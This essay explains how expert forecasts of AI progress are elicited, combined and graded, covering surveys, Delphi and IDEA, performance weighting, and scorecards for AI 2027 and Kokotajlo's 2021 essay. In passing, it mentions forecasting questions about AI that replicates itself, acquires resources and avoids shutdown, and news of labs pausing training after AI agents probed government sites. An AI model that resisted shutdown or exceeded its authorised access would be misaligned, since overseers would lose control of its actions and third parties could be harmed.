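Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It gave full automation of labour, which requires the same for every occupation, a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

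The gap is surprising because occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain it partly by saying that full automation also requires companies to use the machines. But respondents to both questions were told to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether companies would adopt it. Some may have overlooked that instruction.

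Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to other differences between the questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, people estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

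The researchers also asked about timing in two ways. With fixed years, respondents estimated the chance of reaching a milestone within a set time, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. With fixed probabilities, they estimated the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both, but a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. People who see "50 years" in a question may take it as a hint about what is reasonable. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate.

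They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves, giving the two forms of the question equal weight. The average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2047, which is not the same as the median of the researchers' own dates. Using only one form would have put the date at about 2040 or 2057.

### The latest dates

AI Impacts, the research group behind this series of surveys, asked the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the date for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. The group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies,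 because researchers there now publish less at these venues. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than the field as a whole would predict.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting methods, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters. It reported in June 2026 that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute counts AGI as having arrived once most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

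The condition makes the date earlier than it would be in an unconditional forecast. An expert who held both median views would give a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50 per cent some years later, when the conditional chance had risen to 62.5 per cent.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* had a similar problem with people who think a milestone will never arrive. Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which the researchers treated as "never". They discarded answers they couldn't analyse numerically, apparently including these, so the combined date is partly a forecast by people who think the milestone is possible.

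Forecasts can also be misread when a panel will judge the outcome, because the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* noted that the institute had corrected this mistake in an earlier report, with titotal's help. The average expert thought that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched the "rapid" scenario, and the report had originally presented this figure as the scenario's probability. An expert could give that figure because they are sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another could give it because they see a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and otherwise expect no one to. Only the second expert thinks that most of the panel might choose it.

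A looser definition of AGI can give a much earlier arrival date. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as systems that match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. The poll was small and is weaker evidence than the larger surveys.

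| Source | When asked | Milestone | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if by 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |
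| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

These dates don't show that experts changed their minds between 2024 and 2026, because the people, definitions and conditions all differ. The AI Impacts series is better for measuring change, since it repeats nearly the same questions. Its forecast date for when AI could do all tasks moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

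### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method so that experts could learn from one another without the most senior or talkative person dominating. The experts answer anonymously, in rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their answers.

Delphi works well on disagreements that come from misunderstanding. Suppose one expert forecasts automated AI research in 2030, meaning AI that runs experiments, and another forecasts it in 2045, meaning AI that also chooses which problems to study. Once they read each other's reasons, they can see that they answered different questions. But experts may also move towards the middle of the group just because it is the middle, which narrows the spread of the forecast even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

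The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, adds a discussion. Experts study the question and answer privately, then see the group's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the practitioner combines these second estimates mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, which removes one reason to give in to the group.

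For a quantity such as a date, experts following the protocol give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The practitioner then adjusts all the ranges to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2034, and she is 60 per cent confident in a range of 2030 to 2042. To get an 80 per cent range, the practitioner multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, which gives roughly 2029 to 2045. This scaling is an assumption, and the upper end should probably move further because forecasts of AI often have a long tail of late dates.

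### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025 to compare 24 risks. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, each expert needed at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

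The experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20 per cent) took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

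Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers, the experts' comments and summaries of those comments. They could then revise their own answers. The researchers had filled these in from the previous round, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. The main results give the panel's combined judgements, so they don't show how far individual experts moved. The researchers published their data, so others can compare the first answers with the last, which could show whether experts moved towards the group's middle or changed their answers in response to particular arguments.

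Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate who is vulnerable to each risk on a five-point scale. They counted a consensus if at least 90 per cent of experts were within one point of the median and a minimum share chose the median itself (60 per cent according to the article, 50 per cent according to its supplement). The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14 per cent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. On severity, experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

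The panel gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies carried on as before. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they didn't ask the panel for a combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated.

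Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Differences in who took part could explain some of the remaining gap between those forecasts and Saeri and colleagues' estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried, and that experts may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in. The threshold for catastrophe also affects the estimates, and in the pilot study it was $10 billion in losses until the researchers realised that some risks already caused more damage than that every year.

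### Weighting experts by their performance

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed the "classical model" to give more weight to experts who do well on a test. The practitioner asks the experts "seed questions" about quantities in their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the practitioner does or soon will. For each quantity, the experts give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.

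These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, the truth should fall below the lowest value 5 per cent of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45 per cent of the time, and above the highest value 5 per cent of the time. With N seed questions, the model measures the difference between these shares, pᵢ, and the observed shares, sᵢ:

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), summed over the four intervals.

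The calibration score is the approximate probability, taken from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The informativeness score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with a standard background range for the question. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by informativeness, and the practitioner can give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. The practitioner then scales the weights to add up to 100 per cent.

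Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. Half of their misses are too low and half are too high, and their other answers are split equally between the two middle intervals.

| Expert | Truth outside the 90% range | Calibration | Informativeness | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Confident | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Very confident | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | Under 1% |

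The very confident expert gives the most informative ranges but has almost no influence. That expert would have had a third of the weight in an ordinary average of the three experts' forecasts.

Testing the weighted combination on the same seed questions used to set the weights would favour it. Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore set the weights on some seed questions and tested them on others, across 33 applications. The weighted combination usually did better than equal weights, which supports the method for questions similar to the seeds. Seed questions for AI might ask about next year's benchmark scores, chip sales or company revenue, but none of these closely resembles the question of when AI could replace every human worker.

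### Combining probabilities and dates

A practitioner using equal weights still has to choose a formula for combining the experts' probabilities. Suppose one expert gives an outcome a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 50 per cent. The ordinary average is 25.5 per cent. Another method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. Here the odds are 1/99 and 1, and their geometric mean is √(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005. Converting back gives 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9 per cent.

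The ordinary average makes sense if the practitioner thinks only one of two experts has the right model but can't tell which. Pooling the odds makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same underlying strength of evidence with random error, because the errors can partly cancel out. Pooling the odds also gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. The lowest and highest estimates among the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, 0.00002 per cent and about 77 per cent, have an ordinary average of 38.5 per cent, but pooling their odds gives 0.08 per cent.

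With more than two experts, the median limits the influence of extreme views. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave a median 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their mean estimate was 18.3 per cent, and a headline could fairly use either figure.

The method of combining answers matters even more for dates, because a few people may give very late ones. The table uses answers from the 2018 conference survey, in which respondents said how many years it would take for each scenario to have a 50 per cent chance of having happened.

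| Share of human tasks AI can do | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, by many narrow systems | 10 years | 22 years |
| 90%, by many narrow systems | 25 years | 65 years |
| 99%, by one broadly capable system | 50 years | 106 years |

In the last row, the same answers give a date of 2068 or 2124, depending on the formula used to combine them. A practitioner should choose the formula before seeing the results and publish the individual answers so that others can try a different formula.

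### Looking for questions that divide people

Combining opposing views into one number hides the reasons for the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for these reasons with conditional trees, which are simplified networks of questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and asked them which events, if they happened by certain dates, would substantially change their view of AI risk. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

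Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 if the event did or did not happen. From these answers, the researchers calculated a score for how informative each question was likely to be. On average, questions from the trees that were due to be answered by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The score measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do.

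*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a conditional forecast from a pilot study. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent. This figure presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the experts started higher. If so, that one development would close most of the gap between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts' original one.

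The answer to a question can change two people's forecasts without bringing them closer together. Suppose a worried researcher gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a 20 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 1 per cent. The question is whether an independent evaluator will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researcher gives this a 60 per cent chance and the sceptic 20 per cent.

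| | Catastrophe, current estimate | If the evaluator finds it | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | 20% | 26% | 11% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 4% | 0.25% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | 22 | 10.75 |

An observer who averages their forecasts and gives the finding a 40 per cent chance would expect a gap of 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 10.75 = 15.25 points, down from 19. If the observer and both sides had given the finding the same chance, the expected gap would still be 19, as long as the researcher stayed the more worried of the two. A question can narrow a disagreement on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is.

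The institute tried this with real opponents in an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. They exchanged arguments and searched for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

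Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave these a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. The study included only 22 people, whom the organisers had chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most experts would respond.

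### From short questions to long sequences

Sarma and colleagues argue that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to vague ones about the distant future. Superforecasters have shown skill at the former, and AI researchers know the technology, but there is no empirical basis for deciding whether that skill or that knowledge matters more for forecasting AGI. In the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion. If careful procedures drew out the knowledge needed for such questions, the groups might have converged.

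Ordinary calibration tests score forecasts of single events, so they don't show whether someone understands how the steps in a sequence are connected. Suppose an expert gives each of five steps an 80 per cent chance, and events like these happen 80 per cent of the time. She is perfectly calibrated on single steps. The chance that all five happen is 33 per cent if the steps are independent, but 80 per cent if they always happen or fail together.

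Defenders of structured elicitation can reply that a test on short-term questions still detects faults that would harm a long-term forecast. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges miss the truth six times out of ten is unlikely to set better ranges for a question about 2047. Long sequences also begin with steps only a year or two away, and an expert's record on short-term questions is directly relevant to those. A practitioner who refuses to use such records must still weight the experts somehow. Equal weights assume that skill on short-term questions is no guide to skill on long-term ones, which nobody has shown either.

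The reply justifies using tests to remove badly overconfident experts. It is a weaker reason to give one well-calibrated expert five times the weight of another on a question about the 2040s, because small differences between experts on short-term questions may disappear over longer periods.

Researchers could test this with about a hundred sequences of four events, due after one, three, five and ten years. The sequences would need to cover several technologies, since those about AI alone could all fail for the same reason. Experts would estimate the probability of each event, both on its own and if the earlier ones happened, and the probability of the whole sequence. The researchers would weight the experts by their one-year results, then compare the weighted forecasts with equally weighted ones at each later date. If the weights still helped after ten years, both on single events and on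 whole sequences, practitioners would have good reason to use tests on near-term events to weight experts' long-term forecasts. If the weights helped only with single events, practitioners would need to test experts on how events are connected. If the advantage disappeared by the fifth year, equal weights would be the better choice for forecasts further ahead.

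## What comparison with events shows

The first dates in several AI scenarios have passed, though forecasts about 2047 can't be checked yet. Graders have compared the early parts of these scenarios with events, and some were surprisingly accurate. Whether this should raise confidence in the later parts depends partly on how the graders scored the early ones, but more on whether people had disagreed about the claims that came true.

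### From a story to a score

A grader first picks out the statements that events could contradict. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) does this for the years 2022 to 2024 of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Some statements were precise, such as the claim that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Others were vague, such as "The hype is building", which the paper turned into a prediction that hype would build in 2022. Almost any observer could find evidence for that.

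The grader gave each claim 0 points if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or nearly right, and 2 if it was clearly right. To limit the credit for obvious claims, the grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (a prediction with no trend behind it) and multiplied the two numbers. A clearly right claim could therefore earn between 2 and 10 points, depending on its difficulty.

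These ratings took about an hour and came mostly from intuition. A language model that rated some of the same claims differed from the human grader by an average of 0.75 points for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, so two well-informed people would probably agree more closely. But even a precise claim leaves room for judgement. The grader first checked the training-run claim against a model that had used 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fourteenth of the prediction. A reader then pointed out that Grok-2, another model from 2024, had used 3 × 10²⁵, which is much closer to the prediction.

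A hit rate also means little without a baseline. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, lists verdicts on 59 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2024: 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. The hit rate is 53 per cent, or 59 per cent with half credit for partial hits. A coin toss is the wrong baseline for these figures because most of the predictions concerned unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition within a year. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would have scored well without providing any useful information. Vagueness can also raise a hit rate, because vague statements are more likely to be true, as Lifland told AXRP.

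The existing trend is a fairer baseline for a quantity that grows every year. AI 2027 forecast that its leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue a year earlier at about $5.5 billion. A forecaster who tripled that figure would have predicted $16.5 billion, so AI 2027's forecast was only about $1.5 billion closer to the actual figure.

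### AI 2027 after its first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own story in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace, where 1 means the quantity grew as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Quantity | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
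| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Typical path from the 2025 model | 1.04 times the pace |
| 80% time horizon | Curve drawn on the website | 0.66 times the pace |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

They averaged the paces by category and got 58 to 66 per cent, which they summarised as roughly 65. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and they think direct measures of AI's abilities are better evidence of the pace of progress.

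Their reason is sensible, but the choice moves the forecast. To turn a pace into a date, the AI Futures Project counts from April 2025 and places the story's automated coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At a pace of r, the automated coder arrives at

date = 2025.25 + 1.75/r.

A pace of 58 per cent gives April 2028 and a pace of 84 per cent gives May 2027, so the choice of averaging method alone moves the date by 11 months.

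Some of the individual results are also less clear than they look. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points, while the scenario predicted a rise of 13. But *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Unless it had seen the expected answers in training, a model that solved all the other problems would score about 84 per cent, just below the prediction.

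The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the most important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI software research, had scored only 17 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mainly from a change in their starting estimate. After they published AI 2027, a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, so they lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

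A hypothetical example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose they had estimated the speed-up at 1.3 in April 2025 and predicted 1.6 by the end of the year, then decided that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. Measured from the original starting point, the speed-up rose by 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.3, which is 17 per cent of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected one, it rose by 0.25, or 83 per cent. The low score is therefore fair for the level they predicted but harsh for the rate of change. Lifland also concedes that nobody observes the speed-up directly, so the score compares one estimate with another.

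In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its assessment to 70 to 90 per cent. The range reflects different choices about which quantities to include and how to average them. It is not a confidence interval or the probability that the rest of the story will come true. Kokotajlo uses 75 per cent, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027, and he therefore set his own date a month before the model's.

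The rise from 65 to 75 per cent reflects both events and a change in method. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and Lifland thought valuations had caught up. But the graders had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it makes comparing the two figures a poor way to judge whether progress sped up between February and August.

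The authors judged the descriptive predictions without giving them numerical scores. Coding agents spread much as the story said they would, and personal assistants struggled to find users. The leading companies were within about two months of one another, whereas in the story OpenBrain led by three to nine months. Apart from the miss on China, the authors consider public attention their largest error, because the share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem has hardly changed. They now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey question. They may have, but if they replace it after seeing the result, they should still report the original score.

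Outsiders have also checked AI 2027's schedule. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* concludes that AI agents are progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted, although a commenter suspected serious problems in the grading of OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. A commenter on Second Thoughts thinks AI 2027 is two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. So far, events have tested only the first story, and people who reject the second could have predicted much of the first.

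A forecast can also get most of its parts right and still miss the date. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of earlier models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, which forecast advanced AI from computing power. The models were close on spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would improve about 4-fold at the assumed rate and about 243-fold at the actual rate.

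### The 2021 essay

*What 2026 Looks Like* is the best evidence that a detailed storyline can work as a forecast, since Kokotajlo wrote it before ChatGPT existed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* rates 19 of its 35 claims for 2022 to 2024 as clearly right. The evaluation's yearly figures add up to nine partly right and seven wrong, although its total row gives eight and six. The share that was clearly right fell from seven of nine claims for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society.

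Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo had expected companies to stop competing on the size of their models, and AI assistants to arrive in 2026. But he overestimated how fast the industry would build chip factories, and he thought AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps. He now says he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he thinks its effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he feared. Settling the question would require data from the people who run the bots.

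In one of his successful forecasts, Kokotajlo was right about when AI agents would arrive but wrong about how developers would train them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. Grading only the date would miss this error, but it should lower the forecast's score for anyone who wants to use the storyline to decide what would speed AI up or slow it down, because that depends on what causes progress.

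When Collier asked how much this record should raise her trust in AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 extends fewer years ahead than the essay did, but it describes more technical changes, including AI that learns continuously and AI that designs its own successors.

The essay is also worth comparing with bold forecasts that failed, some of which *2025 in AI predictions* collects. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. Neither prediction came true. The essay's many separate successes make pure luck unlikely, but they come from one author and one period.

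### Larger groups of forecasters

Panels reduce the danger of remembering only the successes, because the organisers publish everyone's answers. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people, mostly early in their careers, forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI compared the respondents' answers with the results.

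| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
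| Americans who call technology the main national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The group forecast most benchmarks well and revenue badly. The revenue question gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion. Respondents also made the same mistake about public concern as AI 2027. The last column isn't enough to judge how well calibrated they were, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same event, and one surprise could make most of them wrong.

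People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later forecast benchmark scores about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). A sceptic may expect scores to rise as fast as other forecasters do, but doubt that they mean much. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore does little to show whether human-level machines will arrive early or late.

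Other panels expected slower progress than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After results that included one from GPT-5.2, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Scores from different dates may come from sets of unequal difficulty, because the test's makers keep adding new problems so that models can't memorise the answers. Still, the best model solved none of the hard problems when the test first appeared.

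Forecasts of time horizons have also become outdated quickly. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a mid-January prediction of the 50 per cent horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. The 50 per cent horizon is usually about five times the 80 per cent horizon, which suggests an 80 per cent horizon of at least about three hours.

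AI 2027 predicts a much longer horizon for the end of the year. According to the AI Futures Project, a typical path at the scenario's speed reaches an 80 per cent horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by then. In the project's newer model, a path set to the same speed reaches about a year. Three work weeks at 80 per cent corresponds to roughly 600 hours at 50 per cent, far beyond what METR's current tasks can reliably measure. Grading this prediction will therefore require a test with much longer tasks.

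### How much one event proves

A result is evidence for one forecaster over another only to the extent that they gave it different probabilities. Suppose the first forecaster gave an event a 20 per cent chance and the second 5 per cent. The event happening would favour the first by four to one (0.20/0.05), while the event not happening would favour the second by only about 1.19 to one (0.95/0.80).

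If the event happens, a reader who initially trusted both forecasters equally would give the first an 80 per cent chance of having the better model. If it does not happen, the reader would give the second a 54 per cent chance. It takes about eight such non-occurrences, on unrelated questions, to offset the evidence from one occurrence.

The story's best-known date is a case of this kind. Lifland's corrected 2025 model gave a superhuman coder about a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If a sceptic gave it 1 per cent and it doesn't arrive by then, the result will favour the sceptic's forecast by about 1.4 to one (0.99/0.70), which is less than many critics will claim in January 2028. If it does arrive, the result will favour the model's forecast by about 30 to one (0.30/0.01).

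The multiplication works only for independent pieces of evidence. Higher revenue, higher valuations and more computing power can all result from the same surge of investment, so three correct predictions about them should count for less than three independent ones.

### When the conditions fail

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Pauses in training cast doubt on that condition almost immediately. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated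 Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

A two-week pause makes little difference to a forecast for 2028, and a grader could add two weeks to the deadline. A pause with no end date is harder to account for. If it lasts a year, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, because the conditions it assumed didn't hold. The forecaster is then not penalised for a miss, and a forecaster who can decide afterwards what counts as a slowdown can excuse almost any miss.

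Forecasters can remedy this by fixing the terms in advance. They could say that a forecast lapses if the leading company stops its main training work for more than three months in total, and that shorter pauses extend the deadline by their own length. They could also make a second forecast without this condition, which could be graded whatever happened. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an outsider's assessment of another storyline with dates, holds the grader to similar terms by listing what would change each grade.

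A scenario can predict technical progress too early and still predict the reaction to it too late. AI 2027 places the decision on whether to slow down in late 2027. Real companies began pausing more than a year before that, when their AI was behind the scenario's schedule by the authors' own grading.

### Forecasts that change events

Sarma and colleagues include reflexivity, in which forecasts shape what they predict, among the limits of current methods. A prediction of disaster may frighten a government into preventing it, and the forecaster then looks wrong because the warning worked. A prediction of rapid progress may also attract the investment that produces it. AI 2027 says it is not an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a forecast can have that effect even if nobody intends it.

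Public attention to a benchmark can raise or lower its reported scores. Some of the AI Digest's respondents expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because AI companies train their models specifically to do well on it. Others expected low reported scores on Cybench because a high score might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

The effect of AI 2027 on events in 2026 can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe how the year would have gone without it. The reports of the pauses attribute them to incidents involving AI agents, so there is little reason to think the scenario caused them. Researchers could reduce this problem by sealing some forecasts until their deadlines, so that no one could act on them, and comparing their accuracy with that of published forecasts on similar questions. The ideas behind the sealed forecasts would still circulate, but companies couldn't aim for the exact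 outcomes predicted.

### Claims that would separate the views

Many predictions for 2027 are a poor test of which side is right about the AI 2027 scenario, because both sides accept them. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic who thinks the scenario is "way off" predicts, among other things, that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. In a reply, one of the scenario's authors agreed with most of the sceptic's predictions as a median expectation.

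Anthropic has made a bolder forecast, that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6 per cent. If Anthropic's forecast amounted to a probability of, say, 60 per cent, then the absence of powerful AI by that date would favour the lower estimate by 2.35 to one (0.94/0.40). It would be almost no evidence for or against the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters also expect AGI later than that.

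The best claims are ones that each side would be surprised to lose. If one side gives 70 per cent and the other 20, an occurrence counts 3.5 to one and an absence counts 2.7 to one, so the result is informative either way. Three candidates come close to this:

| Claim | Deadline | Faster view | Slower view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controlled study finds that AI makes a leading company's software engineers at least five times as fast | End of 2027 | About 10 times | About 3.5 times |
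| On tasks that take people weeks, time horizons grow faster and faster relative to effective compute | Mid-2028 | Yes | Steady growth or a plateau |
| A leading AI company has an automated coder | End of 2028 | More likely than not | Very unlikely |

The first row uses Kokotajlo's figures from August 2026, which are a speed-up of 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The slower figure assumes that the excess doubles every year. The first claim is probably the most useful of the three, because it can be checked early and the two views are far apart. Checking it needs a proper experiment, since staff surveys and trials have given such different results. The second claim matters because Kokotajlo says in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's forecasts that an obviously superexponential trend would move him towards much shorter timelines.

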